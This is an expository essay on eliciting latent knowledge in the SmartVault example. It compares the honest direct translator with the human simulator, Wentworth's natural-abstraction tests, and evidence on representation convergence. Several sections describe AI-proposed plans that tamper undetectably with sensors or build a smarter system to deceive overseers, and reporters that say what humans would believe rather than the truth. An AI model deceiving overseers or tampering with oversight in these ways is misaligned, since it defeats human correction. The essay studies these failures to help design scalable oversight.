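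Training depends on how the direct translator compares with the human simulator. To answer any question well, a human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, including how people draw conclusions from what they see. The direct translator is more like a dictionary that lists where each human concept appears in the predictor. In one of ARC's illustrations, the entry for a diamond in the room is a test of whether node 38 equals node 187. A dictionary with short entries should be smaller than a model that has to include the same concepts and how they interact.

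The owner can make the dictionary smaller still by training a reporter for a single question. Christiano and colleagues think reliable answers to even one question might help, because designers could then train a more general reporter to agree with those answers.

With shared concepts, a preference for simple reporters would favour the honest one. ARC's Game of Life example shows how this advantage can reverse when the predictor's variables are very different from ours. But the human simulator may also become more complex, because overseers understand more as they get help from better AI systems, and a reporter that imitates them then has more to imitate. ARC accepts this point but is not sure that human understanding can keep growing more complex without limit.

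### When a short translator is still hard to learn

The 40-bit figure assumes that each coordinate has its own variable. In a neural network, the information is more likely to be spread over many internal values. The translator can still be small if a weighted sum of those values recovers each coordinate.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study translations of this kind for the related problem of learning what people value from their feedback when they misunderstand what an AI system did. They describe a person's ontology as a set of features, each present to some degree in any course of events. Under certain further conditions, a model's features can stand in for the person's if a linear map (a set of weighted sums) converts the model's features into hers and also fits what she believes when she observes the system. For a network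 layer with 10,000 values, the map needs 10,000 weights for each human feature. These weights take far more than 120 bits to specify, but they are few compared with the billions of parameters in a network, and they are easy to train.

One of their examples also shows why a short translation might not be the right one. In an early experiment, an AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People watching the video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and rewarded the system. A weighted sum that tracks whether the hand looks as if it is holding the ball could be just as short as one that tracks whether it is.

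Neither the natural abstraction hypothesis nor Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a linear map, or even a simple one. To get a translator that takes little compute, we must also assume that the predictor stores the concept in a form that a small reporter can decode. There is fairly good reason to expect this, because if later steps in the predictor's computation depend on where the diamond is, those steps must extract its position, and a reporter could presumably do so in the same way.

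ARC has a similar hope even for predictors with alien concepts. It suggests that the direct translator may be no more complex than the part of the predictor that uses the knowledge, plus an amount that depends only on the human's model. The translator might then always be, say, 0.1% as complex as the predictor. Without some bound of this kind, the translator could be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor, and no practical training process could find it. But 0.1% of a very large predictor may still be more complex than a human simulator. A shared concept could make the translator simpler than the human simulator, while ARC's bound would only make it simple enough for training to find.

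In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Gao discusses an argument, credited to the researcher Collin Burns, that the direct translator must have a short description whatever the predictor's concepts are. The argument uses a list of correct answers to questions beyond human ability, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. If such a list could single out the direct translator, the list would serve as its description. Each yes-or-no answer is one bit, so 1,000 answers would add only 1,000 bits to the description.

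Gao accepts that the description may be short but doubts that this helps. Short here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something, regardless of how long that program runs. The translator could still be enormous as a neural network. He imagines a person in a room with a computer that predicts the camera's images by simulating every molecule. She may understand that someone wants to know what is actually happening, but she still has to work it out from the molecules. If no question in training ever required a reporter to do that work, training would not have built the circuits for it.

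A shared concept would remove this obstacle, because the computer would already have computed the diamond's location. Gao writes that this possibility accounts for a sizeable part of his remaining optimism. If the concept of what is actually a tree is easy to reach from the predictor's concepts, strong enough supervision may make it easier for a reporter to use that concept than to imitate people's judgements about trees.

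### Finding the diamond in the video

In 2022, Wentworth sketched how his theory might apply to the vault. He treats the predictor as a probability distribution over observations given actions, P(Observations | Actions), and the video frames as the variables *X*₁ to *X*ₙ. The frames are far from independent, because the same diamond appears in all of them. If one frame shows a tiny flaw in the diamond, other frames will probably show it too.

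His theorems suggest that one can compute a summary *F*(*X*) that contains much less information than the whole video but makes most frames approximately independent. The summary would include the appearance of the diamond and the vault, and any flaw visible in many frames. It would leave out something that appears only in frames 192 and 193, because such a detail helps predict almost none of the other frames.

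The same reasoning applies to patches within a frame. Seeing a few patches of the diamond is enough to estimate its position and orientation, which predict how the remaining patches will look. So position and orientation are also natural abstractions, separate from the shape and optical properties that stay the same throughout the video. At a higher level, the diamond's position and orientation at two successive moments predict them at the next. A learner could work out this simple physical rule from many different sets of three frames, so the rule is itself a natural abstraction.

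Suppose a plan puts a screen in front of the camera at frame 300, showing a simulated diamond. Before the video starts, the predictor assigns a 10% probability to the real stone having a visible scratch. If the camera shows the same stone throughout, seeing a scratch in frame 50 should raise the probability of a scratch in frame 500 from 10% to nearly 100%. If the later image comes from a generic simulation, seeing the earlier scratch should not change that probability. Wentworth infers from this difference that two different abstractions lie behind the two images, even though both look like the diamond. The owner could in principle run this test on every plan without understanding how any of them works.

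The test works only if the simulated diamond is imperfect, as Wentworth says. A thief who films the vault and replays the footage will copy the scratch too. Seeing the scratch in frame 50 would still predict seeing it in frame 500, so the test would find only one diamond. The method might catch fakes that a person would miss, because a good predictor models the footage more precisely than a person does. But it uses only the predicted video. If a fake leaves no trace there, as in ARC's hardest case, the reporter has to use variables inside the predictor that never show up on camera.

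### Separating the diamond from the wall

Wentworth acknowledged several gaps in this sketch. One is the amount of computation needed to find the summary. Resampling the variables until only the summary remains would work in principle. But if the variables are pixels, a single pass through a video of 1,000 frames with a million pixels each takes a billion draws, and the method needs many passes.

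Apart from the resources it needs, the biggest problem he knew of with this method was that it produces a single summary of everything. The diamond's shape, its position at each moment, the wall and the lighting would be mixed in a fairly arbitrary code. The owner might still notice a second diamond by counting how many values the summary can take. For example, if a diamond can have 100 possible appearances, two unrelated diamonds allow 10,000 combinations. But any other change in the room could also alter the count, so she needs to divide the summary into separate things.

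Wentworth proposed to do this by varying how often each variable gets a new value. In practice, every summary gradually loses information during resampling. Resampling the pixels that show the diamond more often would make information about the diamond disappear faster than information about the wall. Resampling every odd-numbered pixel more often would not have this selective effect, because those pixels have no subject in common. How fast different information fades would therefore indicate which parts of the summary belong together. Wentworth had not worked out the mathematics and thought he might need to reformulate the whole theory first.

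The later work on natural latents is such a reformulation, and it makes part of the problem easier. Its conditions apply to whichever parts of the observations a researcher selects, so she can test one candidate concept at a time, perhaps using two views of the diamond. But she now has to select the right parts, and two views of a diamond in the same room also share the lighting.

Sparse autoencoders offer a more practical way to divide a network's internal values into separate features. They are small networks that learn to rewrite those values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can interpret many of these features. Lang and Forré point out that sparse autoencoders are strikingly similar to their own linear translations. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of separate features from the start, which Wentworth's method did not. However, it can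 divide the values in ways that people would not, and nothing in the method ensures that any one feature is the human concept of a diamond.

### What the predictor never computes

A harder problem for Wentworth's approach is that the predictor may not model what happens off camera. Once a screen covers the camera for the rest of the video, the real diamond no longer affects the footage, so an efficient predictor could save computation by modeling only what the screen will show.

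*Is ELK enough?*, which reports joint work with Wentworth, Alex Flint and Rob Miles, develops this into a case where even a direct translator gives the wrong answer. The plan tampers with every sensor, permanently and undetectably, so that the sensors record what they would have recorded if the system had done nothing. The predictor no longer needs to track the real diamond. It reuses its existing diamond variable for the simulated diamond, which behaves just as the real one would have. A reporter that faithfully translates this variable will say that the diamond is in the vault, even if a thief carries the real one off an hour later.

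In this case the predictor has the owner's concept, and training has produced a simple direct translator that reads it. The answer is still wrong because the variable stopped referring to the real diamond when the tampering began. By ARC's criteria this may not count as a failure of ELK, since nothing in the predictor's computation depends on where the real diamond ends up. But the owner still has to decide whether to accept the plan, and the plan contains all the information she needs.

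Wentworth's answer is to run the predictor's own physics forward. If the predictor has learned how positions at two moments determine the next, someone could start from the last moment at which it tracked the real diamond and use that rule to calculate what happens afterwards. The predictor would not need to have done this calculation itself. This seems reasonable, but a rule for the diamond is not enough. A diamond at rest stays at rest unless something moves it, so the calculation also has to include the thief. Someone also has to detect when the variable changes meaning.

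The owner could instead ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must represent whether this has happened, because reusing the variable is only safe if the tampering is permanent. *Is ELK enough?* responds with a plan that builds a second AI system, smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot predict what the second system will do, only that the cameras will keep showing a diamond, just as someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict the result without predicting his moves. The predictor might then have no variable for tampering either, and the owner would have to ask whether the plan creates a system that could tamper. In each case, some question would have exposed the plan, but the owner would have to know which one to ask.

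A commenter on *Is ELK enough?* objected that an AI system cannot exploit facts it does not know. That would be reassuring if a single system did everything, but in the vault a separate search selects the plans. The commenter usually imagines one network doing most of the computation for planning, prediction and reporting, so the reporter can read whatever the planner used. After the discussion that followed, the result was limited to designs in which the reporter has no access to the planner.

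Lazy predictors save effort only when they are confident that nothing later in the video will reveal the theft, and *Is ELK enough?* does not claim that such predictors are likely. In one of ARC's examples, a robber's fake screen eventually rips, and a predictor that had stopped tracking the diamond could not predict what the camera would show through the hole. Most tampering probably carries some risk of discovery, so keeping track of the real room would help a predictor. The exceptions are plans that leave no chance of discovery, which are the ones the owner most needs to reject.

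### How much overlap ELK already assumes

One argument holds that even ARC's version of ELK needs natural abstractions. ARC allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien, but it also assumes that the predictor knows whether the diamond is in the vault and that this knowledge helps it predict. If so, the predictor and its owner must share some concepts. Otherwise, the argument goes, nothing would distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator in terms people could understand, and defining the honest reporter would require everything the predictor knows.

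The argument includes the further claim that the concept must be useful to both the human and the AI for roughly the same reasons. There is only one diamond in the vault, so two concepts that track it should be useful in similar ways. If they were useful for entirely different reasons, it would be hard to see how they were the same concept.

In one counterexample, two systems track the footballer Lionel Messi, one with a hidden GPS device and the other by searching the internet. His location is useful to the first system because he moves continuously, so where he is now limits where he can be a minute later. The second relies on facts about his tournaments and personal life, which help predict where he will be next. According to this argument, ELK has no solution if a predictor and its owner differ in this way, because there may be a natural way to define the concept inside the predictor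 but no natural way to define a direct translator.

This seems too strong if the question is whether he is in the stadium. A reporter for the GPS system compares two sets of coordinates, while one for the internet system has to combine the fixture list, the team news and perhaps his travel plans. That is more work but quite possible. On an ordinary match day, both reporters give the right answer.

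The difference matters more when someone is being deceptive. Suppose he slips out of a back door while the club announces that he is on the bench. The GPS system keeps tracking him. The internet system still places him in the stadium, because it depends on what people have published, much as a human simulator depends on what people would conclude. Both systems have a concept of where he is and are nearly always right, but only the GPS system would help someone who suspected a trick. The vault's owner similarly needs a predictor that tracks the diamond as a physical object, which stays where it is unless something moves it.

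ARC's criteria for knowledge do not require this much, because whatever tracks the diamond inside the predictor need not be a concept people would recognise. A predictor might meet the criteria while modelling individual atoms and never using the idea of a stable clump of them, even if that idea would have helped. So ELK assumes that the predictor's knowledge is about the same diamond as the owner's question, but the natural abstraction hypothesis would have to add that the predictor represents the diamond simply.

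Many proposed solutions rely on a closer match. For example, Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, such as the finished video, in the hope that the reporter will read the diamond's position at an earlier stage. This makes sense only if the predictor works through events in roughly the order they happen.

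## Whether learned concepts converge, and whether they converge on human ones

The first premise is that the predictor has the vault owner's concept of a diamond. Nobody can yet test this on a highly capable predictor, but researchers have measured how similar today's networks are to each other internally and how closely they resemble people. The first comparison bears on Wentworth's convergence claim, and the second bears on his separate claim of human compatibility. The owner needs both claims to be true.

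### Comparing vision models with language models

The best-known evidence that networks converge comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes move towards one shared statistical model of the world as they grow larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks gradually learn about the world that produces them.

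A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, which researchers treat as a point in space. The numbers mean different things in different networks, so researchers compare which points lie close together instead of comparing the numbers directly. Huh and colleagues did this with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it, then the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to that picture's caption. The score is the fraction of the ten pictures whose captions appear in the list of captions, averaged over all the pictures.

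Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to vision models, and that better vision models were more similar to language models. But the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that a language model and a vision model shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours by chance, so the similarity is real. The paper leaves open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

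They also used photographs of scenes to compare 78 vision models with each other. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from one another. The strongest language model in the study was Llama-3-70B, released in 2024.

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why convergence should increase with scale. First, each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world. Many representations are good enough for telling cats from dogs, but fewer of them also help with judging distances and reading signs. Second, a small network may be unable to express the best representation and will end up with its own approximation, while large networks of different designs can all reach it. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, and they think this preference is stronger in larger networks, so the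 extra capacity does not make their representations more varied. They limit the argument to systems that perform many tasks, much as Wentworth did in his reply to Harwood, because a specialised system may find a shortcut.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also proves convergence for an idealised case. Suppose a learner has to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* will equal their pointwise mutual information, log[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))], plus a constant. If a diamond and a pedestal appear together eight times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Suppose also that each event in the world produces one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share a picture or a sentence. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as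 the corresponding sentences, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences end up with the same similarities.

The vault violates this assumption because a perfect fake and a real diamond are different events that produce the same picture, so no learner can tell them apart from the picture alone. Huh and colleagues accept that when observations lose information, two representations can match only up to a limit set by the information they share. They leave open how much this matters in practice, but it matters a great deal for ELK.

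### Translating between models without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in the same pattern, we should be able to translate between them by matching the patterns, without any examples of which points correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text encoders, models that turn a passage into a single embedding.

Their system, vec2vec, uses small networks to connect each encoder to a shared space. During training, another network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that the network misclassifies as genuine. Vec2vec is also trained to leave an embedding unchanged when it passes through the shared space and back to its own encoder, or makes a round trip through the other encoder, and to keep passages about as close together after translation as before.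 The training data were embeddings of a million passages per encoder, with no overlap between the two sets, from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers.

Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether the correct embedding was the nearest to it among 8,192 candidates. It was nearest in 99% of translations from Granite, an encoder released in 2024, to GTR, a 2021 encoder with a different design. The worst pairing, from E5 to GTR, scored 82%. Some of the other successes are weaker evidence for convergence. Three of the encoders were built on the same older model, BERT, and their embeddings matched at least 99% of the time without any translation, probably because of this shared origin.

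The translations mostly worked on tweets but often failed on hospital records. From Granite to GTE, the correct embedding was the nearest to the translation for only 8% of the records, and from GTR to E5 for only 1%. Both rates are much better than chance but too low to identify a particular record reliably.

ARC's difficulty was that nobody knows how to specify the map between two ontologies. Jha and colleagues show that a computer can sometimes find such a map from the shape of the data alone. But their method needs a very large set of embeddings from each side, and nobody can export the owner's concepts as embeddings. The translation was also least reliable on specialised text unlike the training data, and an overseer would probably need it most in unfamiliar cases. The models tested were fairly small. Most of the encoders had between 109 and 278 million parameters, and one additional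 test used a model with 4 billion.

A reporter looking for a diamond needs only one concept, so evidence about individual features is more relevant than evidence about whole representations. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. For language models, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to split each model's internal values into features, then pairs features that tend to be active on the same text. It finds significant similarity between the resulting sets. *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a single dictionary of features for several language models.

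These results fit the hypothesis, but matching needs a careful baseline, because a search through thousands of features for the best match will find some that correlate by chance. And if two language models were trained on much the same web pages, a shared feature may reflect the habits of people who write on the web as much as the structure of the world.

### Corrected scores and larger samples

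Searching for the best match can also inflate similarity scores between whole networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more similar even when they have nothing in common. One cause is width. If each of 1,024 samples is represented by several thousand numbers, two random sets of points will appear related, and the effect grows as the number of dimensions rises relative to the number of samples. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to produce a high score by chance.

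To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, then repeat the calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a cut-off that about 95% of the shuffled scores fall below. Real scores that do not exceed the cut-off become zero, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect score remains 1. For example, if the cut-off is 0.1, a raw score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.33.

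Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the families in the original study. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities among the samples at once, and its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but found little evidence of convergence on an overall layout. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

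Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the correction may have removed the trend in CKA. When the best score across all layers is used, the score expected by chance rises more for some models than others, and subtracting it can turn a rising trend into a falling one. When they instead compared fixed layers, either middle or final, corrected CKA still increased with language model size. They consider it an open question whether the overall layouts are converging.

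A larger sample poses a more serious problem for the nearest-neighbour result. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle if the set has nothing closer, so two models can pick the same neighbour without having much in common. With millions of pictures, a vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

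In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how the agreement score changes as the number of candidate neighbours grows. For DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model from 2023, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept far more of their agreement. When the researchers instead kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the sample (150,000 pictures out of 15 million), the score for vision and language remained stable as the sample grew. The two models therefore agree about the general region in which a picture belongs but not about its closest neighbours there.

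Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a bigger set are closer to the original picture. This is a reason not to treat the fall as evidence that the two models have nothing in common, but the models still don't agree as closely as they would if their representations were identical.

Koepke and colleagues also gave the language models longer captions. This increased their agreement with vision models, but the benefit levelled off after about 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. On a measure of how the models rank all the similarities in a set of photographs, agreement between vision and language reached only 51–58% of the level between vision models, but within single categories of object it reached 77–85%. The result within categories suggests that the models share some finer structure,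 which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that they share only coarse structure.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the upward trend has continued in newer models, using 55 language models from the BLOOMZ family of 2022 to recent releases. When they measured ability by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the original study's trend line predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 worse than guessing their average would have. The trend line did somewhat better when they measured ability by next-word prediction or common-sense text completion, but many recent models do so well on those tests that the scores do little to distinguish them.

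*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) suggests that poor captions caused part of this problem. It compares 21 language models, including Qwen and DeepSeek models from 2025, with the vision model DINOv3. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its similarity to the vision model was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed human-written ones. It was still 0.59 after another model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' accuracy seems to matter, rather than their length. Similarity did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics, which has less to do with how things look.

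The table shows how much the results depend on the comparison.

| Models compared | Candidates | Neighbours shared, out of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language models up to 2024 | 1,024 | Up to 1.6 | Huh and colleagues |
| DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA | 1,024 | 1.35 | Koepke and colleagues |
| DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA | 15 million | 0.08 | Koepke and colleagues |
| DINOv2 or DINOv3 and recent text encoders, with human-written captions | 1,024 | More than 3 | *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* |
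| Two models of the same kind | 1,024 | About 5 | *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* |

The recent evidence for convergence uses samples of 1,024, so it mainly concerns coarse structure. At that level the evidence is good, and it extends to language models from 2025. None of these comparisons include the strongest closed systems, because outside researchers cannot read their internal values.

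Results comparing models of the same kind are probably the most relevant to the vault. The predictor learns from video and the owner watches video, so they have more in common than a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text. But most models of the same kind also have similar designs and training data, which a person does not share.

### Whether better models are more like people

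*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared vision models with people, using 1.46 million judgements in which people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. A model's choice was the picture left over after taking the two with the most similar representations. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of such disagreements, no model could match more than about 67% of the judgements, while guessing would match a third.

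A model's accuracy at classifying images was barely correlated (0.099) with how well it matched human judgements. Model size and architecture also made essentially no difference. The training data and the objective mattered much more. Models trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled images, matched human judgements more closely. The study covers models up to 2022, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

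This is some evidence against the idea that scale alone brings a network to human concepts. But Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that a network's representation matched human judgements much better after a linear transformation trained on some of those judgements. The improvement carried over to objects not used in training and to two other sets of human judgements. So the networks contained more of the human concepts than the similarities between their representations of objects suggested, and a simple linear map could recover them. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover, but those related to sport or royalty were not, perhaps because they depend more on what people do with an object than on what it looks like.

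Some evidence suggests that learned concepts do converge on human ones. Huh and colleagues replicated an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them. In the earlier study, the resemblance was closer in larger models. However, colour is a favourable case because people mention colours constantly and the human arrangement is simple.

The trend reverses more clearly in comparisons with brains. Neuroscientists record how cells in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, respond to pictures, then test how well a weighted sum of a network's internal values predicts those responses. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the responses better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this held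 only until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. At that point the best networks explained about half the variation in the cells' responses, and more accurate networks have since done worse.

Linsley and colleagues checked this with other recordings and several hundred vision models, and found the same pattern. Of the models, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperforms people, predicted the cells' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 model.

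A third test suggests why. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of a picture that helped them recognise what was in it. Linsley and colleagues compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. As networks became more accurate, the match improved up to a point, then fell sharply. The most accurate networks made more use of backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. A network that recognises a diamond partly by its pedestal will be right about most photographs of diamonds, but it may not have the owner's concept of a diamond.

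*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains also approximate the ideal representation in the Platonic hypothesis, whatever pushes models towards that ideal should also push them towards brains. In vision, higher accuracy seems to have brought models closer to brains only up to a certain level, but Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision models were more similar to each other. These two findings come from different measures and sets of models, so they do not prove that vision models are converging on something other than human vision. But they show why agreement between models is weak evidence that a model has our concepts.

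The decline may also be weaker evidence about concepts than it first seems. The recordings come from a part of the monkey brain that responds to pictures within a fraction of a second, and a network could recognise the same objects as a person by entirely different steps. For the vault, it would be enough if the predictor learned a variable for the diamond, even if it computed that variable from features that no primate uses. But that variable may stop tracking the diamond when those features are misleading.

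### What similarity scores leave out

Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose part of an animal's brain becomes active when the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The activity could be a representation of horses that is sometimes mistaken, or a representation of "horse or cow on a dark night" that is always right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures cannot resolve this, because they only show which things vary together. It calls for tests of how a system uses a representation in a task.

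In the vault example, the two candidate concepts are "diamond" and "diamond or perfect fake". Suppose two predictors have each learned a variable that is on whenever the video shows a diamond. On any sample without perfect fakes, the two networks could get a perfect similarity score whether their variables tracked the diamond or its appearance.

A low score can be just as misleading. Imagine a predictor that describes each scene with 1,000 numbers of about equal weight, one of which records whether the real diamond is present. The other 999 would almost entirely determine which scenes were close together, so a scene's nearest neighbours could be completely different for the predictor and the owner, even though a reporter would only have to read one number to answer her question. Muttenthaler and colleagues found a less extreme version of this, in which a linear map can recover a human concept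 that is not apparent from a network's own similarities.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, language models used between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, but about 100 were enough to capture nearly all their agreement with vision models. This also suggests that the shared part of a representation may be small, though a reporter does not need a large one.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that embeddings learned from different kinds of data do have similar structure, but that there is no good reason to think they are approaching a single ideal. One objection is that Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint as a probability distribution over events. Such a distribution is a fact about the world, not a representation of it, so representations cannot literally converge to it. The argument for ELK does not require an endpoint. If today's predictors and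 their successors have our concept of a diamond, it doesn't matter whether they would eventually agree about everything.

### Human and new concepts in AlphaZero

The networks discussed so far learned from photographs and text that people produced, so they may have picked up human concepts from us rather than from the world. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, instead learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and became much stronger than any human player. If it has human chess concepts, it found them independently.

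In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. They took about 100,000 positions from a database of human games and a long list of concepts that people use, such as whether a king is safe or whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Many of the concepts came from the part of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, where programmers had written down human knowledge about evaluating positions. For each concept, the researchers trained linear models to predict it from AlphaZero's internal values at different layers and different points in training.

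Many of the concepts could be predicted accurately from the trained network, and they appeared as it learned to play. The study also related AlphaZero's assessments of positions to the pieces on the board to estimate how much it valued each piece. During training, these values approached the ones in chess books, which the program had not been given. In those books, a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

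This is some of the best evidence for premise 1, because it concerns specific concepts in a system that plays far above human level and learned without human examples. It also matches what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts for two learners in the same environment. But chess is unusually favourable to convergence, because people and AlphaZero share the same board, rules and goal. The whole board is also always visible, so a position contains no equivalent of a diamond that someone has secretly replaced. Moreover, being able to predict a concept from AlphaZero's internal values does not prove that the program uses that concept to choose moves. The same problem arises when researchers try to read out what a model knows.

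Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then searched for concepts that people do not have, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They treated a direction in AlphaZero's internal values as a candidate concept if it separated the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position from worse lines it had searched. They kept candidates that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, and that fitted the internal values from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games.

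In the final experiment, four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Some of the concepts broke with the usual principles of chess, for example by giving up material for a less obvious advantage elsewhere.

So a system can have human concepts and also others that help it play better than people do. The result is an encouraging sign that people can learn some of these other concepts, although four players are too few to show how much they learned. The researchers had also discarded any concept that a weaker network could not learn from examples, so the experiment cannot show how many of AlphaZero's remaining concepts are beyond human players. This would matter most for ELK if the answer to an ordinary question,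 such as whether a player is winning, depended on concepts that people cannot learn. A reporter that used only AlphaZero's human concepts might then answer as a strong grandmaster would, and make the same mistakes.

### How much agreement ELK needs

ELK requires less agreement than the Platonic hypothesis claims, but the agreement it requires is stricter. The predictor can have many concepts that people lack, and can organize the rest in any way. But for each question the owner asks, it must have a variable, or a simple combination of variables, that tracks what she is asking about, even when the evidence available to her suggests a different answer.

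Similarity studies have not measured this. They show that networks increasingly share broad categories, at least in vision and language models up to 2025. They also show that some human concepts are easy to recover from a network even when the similarities among its representations don't match human similarity judgments. Specific human concepts have also been found in AlphaZero, which plays chess better than people do, but chess has no hidden facts. The vision results suggest caution about extrapolating, because networks' similarity to primates rose for years before it began to fall.

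A more direct test would use a simulated vault, where the experimenters know what happened to the diamond. They could separately train several predictors with different designs on footage in which a good fake sometimes becomes detectable later. They could then check whether each predictor had a simple variable for the real diamond while no viewer could tell it from a fake. If the predictors consistently developed that variable, and larger ones did so more reliably, that would support premise 1 in the cases where the owner depends on it.

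Developers may also be able to influence whether networks learn human-like concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training data and objectives matter more than model size, and Linsley and colleagues made networks more like primates by training them to attend to the parts of a picture that people had highlighted. The second method relies on people knowing which parts matter, so it cannot train a network to distinguish a diamond from a fake that fools them. Needing this method would also weaken the case for natural abstractions, which were supposed to supply the concept without this training.

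## Why a shared concept does not by itself pick out the honest reporter

Even if every predictor trained on the vault developed a simple variable for the real diamond, the owner would still need a reporter that reads it. Training selects a reporter by its answers, and the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people can check them. A shared concept solves this problem only if it leads training to find the direct translator instead of the human simulator.

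### Real trees and convincing ones

In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Gao points out that a model may have two different concepts that fit the word "tree". People decide whether something is a tree by some mental procedure, which a good enough fake will fool. A model that predicts what people say and do will benefit from learning this procedure. If someone cuts down a tree and puts a convincing papier-mâché copy in its place, passers-by will go on calling it a tree. To predict what they say, the model has to represent what they will think, whatever the object is made of.

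People also mean more than this by "tree". Someone who learns that the object is papier-mâché will say she was wrong to call it a tree, and she would accept correction from a biology textbook. Gao considers defining a real tree as whatever she would call a tree if she kept learning this way indefinitely. He isn't sure the definition works, because the process might never settle, might settle on something other than trees, or might take an extremely long time. Even if it works, this concept is much less useful for predicting what she will do this afternoon than the procedure she actually uses.

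What a person believes may be about as natural a concept as what is true, under Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions. Suppose the vault's owner believes that her diamond is safe. She tells her husband so, lists it when she renews her insurance and does not call the police. Each action is evidence of that belief (redundancy), and anyone who already knows the belief learns little about one action from the others (mediation). Both conditions hold approximately, as they do for the diamond and two views of it. So the natural abstraction hypothesis gives us reason to expect a system that models people to have concepts of both what is true and what they believe.

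Gao thinks the owner cannot solve the problem by telling the model, in English, to report what is actually there, because the model has to interpret that instruction too. "Actually there" could mean "there as far as a careful person can tell", and every example people can label fits both readings.

A commenter on Gao's post expected the problem to go away once people reward models for acting in the world, because a model rewarded for cutting down trees must learn which objects the word "tree" refers to. Gao replied that the reward still comes from the same fallible procedure. Someone who cannot tell a papier-mâché tree from a real one will reward the model for cutting down either.

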